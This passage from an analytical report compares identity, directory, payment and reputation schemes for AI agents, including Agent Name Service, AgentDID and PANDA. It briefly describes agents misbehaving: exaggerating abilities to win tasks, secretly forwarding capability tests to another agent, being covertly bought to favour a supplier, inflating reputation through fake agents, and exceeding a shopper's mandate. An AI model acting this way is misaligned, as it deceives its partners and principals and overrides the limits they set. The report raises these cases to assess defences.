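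Each client decides how many of these checks to make. Courtney and colleagues name three levels. At Bronze, the client checks only the web certificate. At Silver, it also checks the DNS fingerprint, and at Gold, it checks the log as well. The DNS check works only if the domain's owner has switched on DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS records, and many owners haven't.

Even a Gold check would not stop the fraudster in the example. He controls the lookalike domain, so he can register an agent on it, get both certificates and appear in the log. Owners can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for organisations, or a web certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation's identity, but both are optional. The payment agent is safe only if it already has the supplier's real domain or requires one of these two credentials.

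ANS is also weak against undeclared model changes. Owners are supposed to register a new version whenever they change an agent's software or capabilities, and the log proves what they declared and when. But the authority does not inspect the running program, so an owner who swaps the model without declaring it keeps the old name and certificates. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on running software to future work.

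Some of the publicity for ANS promises more than this. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writes that ANS allows businesses to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, and would let agents confirm what others are authorised to do. Sine is the chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and helped develop ANS. The April 2026 draft has no way to check an agent's software against its registered version. As for authorisation, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the Agent Name Service project's own website, explains that ANS establishes identity and that applications still decide what another agent may do.

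Sine also imagines a supplier that secretly buys the agent a company uses to choose suppliers, and makes it favour the supplier's own products. The registration authority retests control of the domain at each renewal, and monitoring services watch for a change in its registered owner. But if the supplier buys the whole firm that owns the domain, both checks may show nothing unusual.

### Who runs the registry

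Courtney and colleagues design ANS so that any organisation can run a registration authority or a log. They hope for a market of competing authorities under a standards body like the one for web certificates, but this is still a plan. They call the authority and the log "chokepoints" in the flow of trust.

GoDaddy already runs a registry. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, its public certificate authority signs web certificates for agents whose owners do not supply them, a private ANS authority signs the identity certificates, and the log is at a GoDaddy web address. A customer could therefore depend on GoDaddy for its agent's domain, web certificate, registration and log entry. An earlier GoDaddy article, *Building trust at internet scale*, calls the registration authority the "central orchestrator".

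One company could forge a registration and also control the log that is supposed to expose forgeries. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root code regularly on an independent public ledger, so that the operator cannot rewrite old entries unnoticed. The operator could still add a new false entry, which the domain's owner would have to notice. They also want agents to be able to register with one company and use another's log, once there are several to choose from.

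The authority can revoke a registration, and must do so if somebody else takes control of the domain. Monitoring services can report that an agent's published records have changed, but the authority may not act on one monitor's report alone, and it must check the evidence itself before suppressing the agent. Suppression removes the agent from directories that follow the log and, unlike revocation, can be reversed. These rules are sensible protections against malicious reports, but Courtney and colleagues leave the rules for settling disputes to a later paper, so the draft offers no independent appeal to an owner who thinks the authority was wrong.

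An outage at the registration authority would not stop agents that have already registered, because they hold their own certificates. New agents and new versions would have to wait to register. If the log is unreachable, an agent falls back to checking the certificate and DNS, and records that it did so. An agent can also carry a signed receipt from the log, which others can check offline. But an old receipt proves only that the agent once registered, and somebody may have revoked the registration since. ANS therefore favours availability over integrity, as browsers do when they cannot check for revocation. An agent about to send $50,000 should probably wait until it can reach the log.

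The draft requires an authority to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The authority must also be able to process 1,000 registrations an hour. A million agents that each changed once a week would need about 5,950 registrations an hour, so a large population would need several authorities, much greater capacity or less frequent updates. If updates are slow or expensive, owners will be tempted to change their agents without registering the new version.

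### Five kinds of directory

ANS leaves others to build directories where agents can search for a partner. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches. The researchers are not neutral, because they include staff of Cisco, where one of the five began, and designers of another.

The MCP Registry, which lists servers that offer tools to agents, is the most centralised of the open directories. A publisher logs in with a GitHub account and must prove control of a company's domain to use it in a listing. Applications copy the list from time to time and serve their users from the copy, so a short outage should have little effect. The registry holds only descriptions. The programs stay on public software sites such as npm and Docker Hub, and the registry does not scan them, so a listing is no evidence that a tool is safe.

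A2A doesn't need a registry. An agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file at a standard address on the owner's website that describes the agent's skills and how to log in. The two sides then arrange login credentials outside the protocol. This is close to a purely bilateral system, although the website's certificate still comes from a central certificate authority.

Nobody checks what an owner writes on an agent's card. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the security team Trustwave SpiderLabs showing that a malicious agent could win most of the tasks on offer by exaggerating its abilities, without having to fake its identity.

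Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory that Microsoft runs for other companies. A company's administrators can use it to decide which systems each agent may reach, and to switch an agent off. This suits a firm that governs all of its own agents, but it is less useful to an outsider deciding whether to trust one of them.

AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service spreads its records across many servers. It identifies each record by a digest of its contents, so any server can hold a copy but cannot alter it unnoticed. To find an agent that translates contracts, for example, a user's software searches a table shared by the servers. The table links each skill to the digests of matching records, and each digest to the servers that hold a copy.

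Publishers sign their AGNTCY records through Sigstore, a public signing service. Singh and colleagues concede that Sigstore is partly centralised, and suggest also recording signatures on a blockchain. Spreading the records over many servers protects against an outage but does not remove the need for a trust anchor. It also makes a bad record harder to withdraw, because a server that receives no notice of the problem can keep supplying its copy.

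NANDA, a project with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps a small index that points to a separate document of facts about each agent. Outside bodies can sign individual claims in the document, for example that the agent has a particular skill. NANDA also offers a more private way to look up the facts, which matters because a rival could learn a lot from seeing who a company's agents are looking for.

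These directories can work together. AGNTCY's directory, for example, can now verify ANS identities. In 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced DNS-AID, another project, which lets agents find each other through DNS without a central registry.

### Identity without a registry

Xu and colleagues try to let agents prove their identity without a central service. In AgentDID, the person or company that controls an agent creates a decentralised identifier and records it on a blockchain with the agent's public key. The agent then collects credentials, which are signed statements from issuers about who made the agent, which model it runs, which tools it can use and how it scored on standard tests.

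When two agents meet, the verifier sends a random number, and the other agent signs it together with its credentials. The verifier looks up the signer's public key on the blockchain, confirms the signature and checks that each credential comes from an issuer on the verifier's own list. Because each agent chooses which issuers to trust, this is an example of polycentric governance.

AgentDID also tests the agent's current condition. In the experiments, the agent had to summarise a short text, report the time and use its tools to calculate a digest of the text. The two agents can also compare digests of their conversation so far, to detect whether one has lost part of it. These tests can show that an agent is working, but a fraudulent agent can also pass them. An agent that lacks a tested ability could pass by secretly sending the test to a better agent.

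Registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices. A complete check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs did at once. If a million agents made 500,000 deals a day, and one side checked the other before each deal, about 78 checks would be in progress at any moment, somewhat more than Xu and colleagues tested. A 13.5-second delay hardly matters for a large order, but it would be a nuisance for a purchase worth a few cents.

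The paper's title calls AgentDID "trustless", but its security proof assumes that issuers act honestly. An issuer that signs false statements can mislead every agent that trusts it. Reid and colleagues found that no issuer of agent credentials is widely trusted, which is a serious problem for AgentDID. If a few issuers do become popular, they will be hubs that many agents depend on.

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) avoids separate issuers by having members vouch for newcomers, as PGP users did. A newcomer proves its identity to one or more members by some outside means, and they sign a certificate containing its key, identity and skills. Each agent starts from a trust anchor, which can be itself or one of the group's founding agents. It accepts every agent it can reach from there through a chain of certificates, up to a maximum length it chooses.

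In a test, 1,000 agents joined over one minute, each with certificates from two existing members. With chains of up to three certificates, agents that started from a founding agent trusted nearly 70% of the group, while those that started from themselves trusted about 100 others, or 10%. The founders probably reached more agents because they were there from the start and had vouched for many of the early members.

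The founding agents make the system far more useful, but they also bring back something like a hub. An attacker who steals a founder's key can win the trust of every agent that uses that founder as its anchor.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru report a "precision" above 99%, but this measures the share of trusted agents that were still running, not the share that were honest. They chose at random which agents vouched for newcomers, and included none that tried to cheat. The design looks vulnerable to cheating because one chain of certificates is enough to make an agent trusted, so a single dishonest member well within the limit on chain length can vouch for any number of fakes.

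In a test where at least one agent crashed during every question-answering task, PANDA completed all the tasks, while three other systems completed none. One of the three, AgentNet, has no central coordinator, like PANDA, so decentralisation alone does not explain PANDA's success. PANDA also detects failed agents, finds replacements and continues from the work already done, and a system with a central coordinator could do the same.

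The table compares all eight systems. The answers follow from how each one is designed, not from experience of real outages.

| System | Who holds the trust anchor | Who can remove an agent | What agents can do if the hub is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Public and private certificate authorities, and the log's operator | The registration authority | Use existing certificates, but not register |
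| MCP Registry | The registry, which relies on GitHub and DNS | The registry's operator | Use saved copies of the list |
| A2A agent cards | The authorities behind web certificates | Nobody centrally, but others can refuse to deal | Carry on, since there is no shared directory |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft | The company's administrators | Work until their current logins expire |
| AGNTCY | Sigstore | Each server can drop a record, but others may keep it | Get the record from another server |
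| NANDA | The bodies that sign the facts | The index can drop its entry | Use facts they have saved |
| AgentDID | The blockchain, and the issuers each agent trusts | Nobody can delete the identifier, but issuers can stop renewing credentials | Use saved keys, but not look up new ones |
| PANDA | Each agent itself, or the founding agents | Each agent decides for itself | Carry on, since each keeps its own list |

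None of these systems can stop a removed agent from dealing with partners that don't check whether it has been removed. Removal is effective only if the marketplaces and payment services the agent depends on refuse to serve it.

### Payments and mistaken purchases

Card networks can impose that kind of exclusion. They are also the most complete hubs available to agents today, because they set the terms for buyers' and sellers' banks, carry the payments, and rule on disputes that the banks cannot settle themselves.

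Mastercard and Visa announced schemes for payments by AI agents in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute card number for purchases that the cardholder has approved. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a key that Visa publishes. In each scheme, the card network holds the trust anchor and can exclude an agent.

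Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also announced in 2025, adds evidence of what the principal wanted. The shopper signs a mandate, which either approves a particular basket or sets limits on what the agent may buy while the shopper is away. In Fortune's example of the unwanted shirt, nothing connected the charge to the task. A mandate could have done so, but it can settle only the terms it contains. If a shopper authorises "a good winter coat" for up to $200 and receives a thin one, an arbiter still has to decide what "good" and "winter" meant.

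Better evidence also doesn't determine who pays. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised charges. For a debit card, the limit is $50 if the holder reports the loss of the card within two business days, and rises after that. These rules deal mainly with thieves. If a shopper gave an agent the card details, the bank may treat the agent's purchases as authorised, even if the agent ignored an instruction. The shopper would then have to seek a refund from the shop or compensation from the agent's provider.

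Most of this loss should probably fall on whichever party could have prevented it most easily. If the agent exceeded a clear mandate, that party is usually its provider. It is the shop if the shop charged more than the mandate allowed, and the shopper if the shopper signed a careless mandate. A card network could write such rules for everyone who uses its scheme, while two agents would have to agree on them before each deal between strangers.

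When a card network fails, those who rely on it may be unable to pay. On 1 June 2018, about 5.2 million Visa payments failed across Europe. Visa told a British parliamentary committee that a switch in one data centre had partly failed, which kept the backup from taking over properly. Two agents facing such an outage could wait, use another network, or trade on credit if they knew each other well enough.

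### Very little evidence about conduct

An agent with a valid identity, a genuine mandate and a working payment token can still mislead its partners or deliver poor work. Courtney and colleagues divide trust into three layers. ANS covers identity. Outside auditors are supposed to supply evidence about how well an organisation runs its agents, and separate scoring services are supposed to use transaction records and disputes to track how agents behave.

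Audits can quickly become outdated. Courtney and colleagues expect some to be annual, and if an agent changes every week, a yearly audit covers only one version in 52. Reputation has a similar weakness. ANS lets scoring services attach an agent's record to its domain, which prevents the agent from escaping a bad record by changing its version number but also lets new, untested software inherit a good one.

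Shared reputation scores are also easy to manipulate, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents can inflate or poison them. Suppose a seller has a score of 50% because customers were unhappy with half of its 100 real deals. Anyone who owns a domain can create as many subdomains as they like and register an agent on each. If those agents report 1,000 successful deals with the seller, its score rises to 1,050 out of 1,100, or 95%. The same agents could file false complaints against a rival.

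A scoring service can limit this by counting each principal once, however many agents it runs. ANS allows for this if owners supply a Legal Entity Identifier, but a cheat will leave it out. Giving little weight to ratings from unidentified principals would help, but it would also discount ratings from honest individuals and small firms without an identifier. Requiring proof of payment for each rating would make fake deals more expensive but wouldn't prevent them, because the cheat would only be moving money between its own accounts.

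Moltbook, a social network for agents, had roughly 88 agents for every human principal, so a count of agents' votes there would have meant little. In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found that outsiders could read the platform's database, which contained the agents' login keys. Anyone with an agent's key could post under its name. A valid certificate for Moltbook's website would not have alerted visitors to impersonation, and neither would a signature on each post if the platform had kept the signing keys in the same database. ANS avoids storing private keys centrally by leaving them with each agent's host.

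### Who wants which arrangement

Chan and colleagues argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that making each agent safer is not enough, and that societies also need systems outside the agents. These systems would link actions to agents and their principals, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. They can include hubs, but some of the protocols could also work between pairs of agents.

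*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, favours stronger central safeguards. It proposes that agents trade inside controlled virtual markets, with audits, reputation systems and human oversight. Krier, a co-author, also argues that low-effort bargaining between agents could replace many central rules. The two positions are compatible, because agents can choose their own terms inside a market whose operator controls entry and watches for harm. But the operator needs power over the market, and a captured operator could do a lot of damage.

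Laws and Nita-Rotaru object that a central authority becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure as the population grows. They also point out that some settings may have no party that everybody trusts to fill the role. The second objection is more persuasive, because engineers can add capacity and backup servers but can't make rival companies or governments trust whoever runs the system.

Standards organisations mostly favour open rules that many operators can follow. The ANS draft was on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but it was an independent submission, which anyone can make. It expired on 15 October 2026. Work has continued at the Linux Foundation, which announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as a standard free of "centralized control" (Linux Foundation, 2026). In November, the foundation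 made ANS an official project with a technical steering committee. The specification now has seven parts, all still drafts.

Courtney and colleagues expect governments to make verifiable agent identity compulsory, but their evidence is thin. They cite an EU rule on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, which does not require agents to identify themselves to each other. They also note that NIST, the US standards agency, requested public comments on agent security in early 2026, but that request may not lead to a rule.

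The Linux Foundation is becoming a hub for agent standards. It took over AGNTCY with backing from Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat (Linux Foundation, 2025). It also set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which owns MCP and had 146 members in February 2026, including new members American Express, Huawei and JPMorgan Chase (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Having so many members makes it hard for one firm to capture the standards. But the 18 new members in the higher-paying Gold tier were all companies, and rules that suit large firms could still be expensive for small ones to follow.

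Firms that would profit from running a hub are among the strongest supporters of open standards. GoDaddy (2025) listed the launch of its ANS service among its business highlights, and it sells the domains and certificates that ANS agents need. Sine argues that without a common standard, agents will work well only inside a few companies' private systems. This concern is reasonable despite GoDaddy's interest in the outcome. An open standard should make it easier for customers to leave a bad operator, but only once they have another one to move to.

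There is little evidence yet of how widely ANS is used. The Linux Foundation reports that 11 organisations support it and that AGNTCY's directory can check ANS identities, but an organisation can support a standard without registering any agents. GoDaddy's description of its registry gives no count of registered agents.
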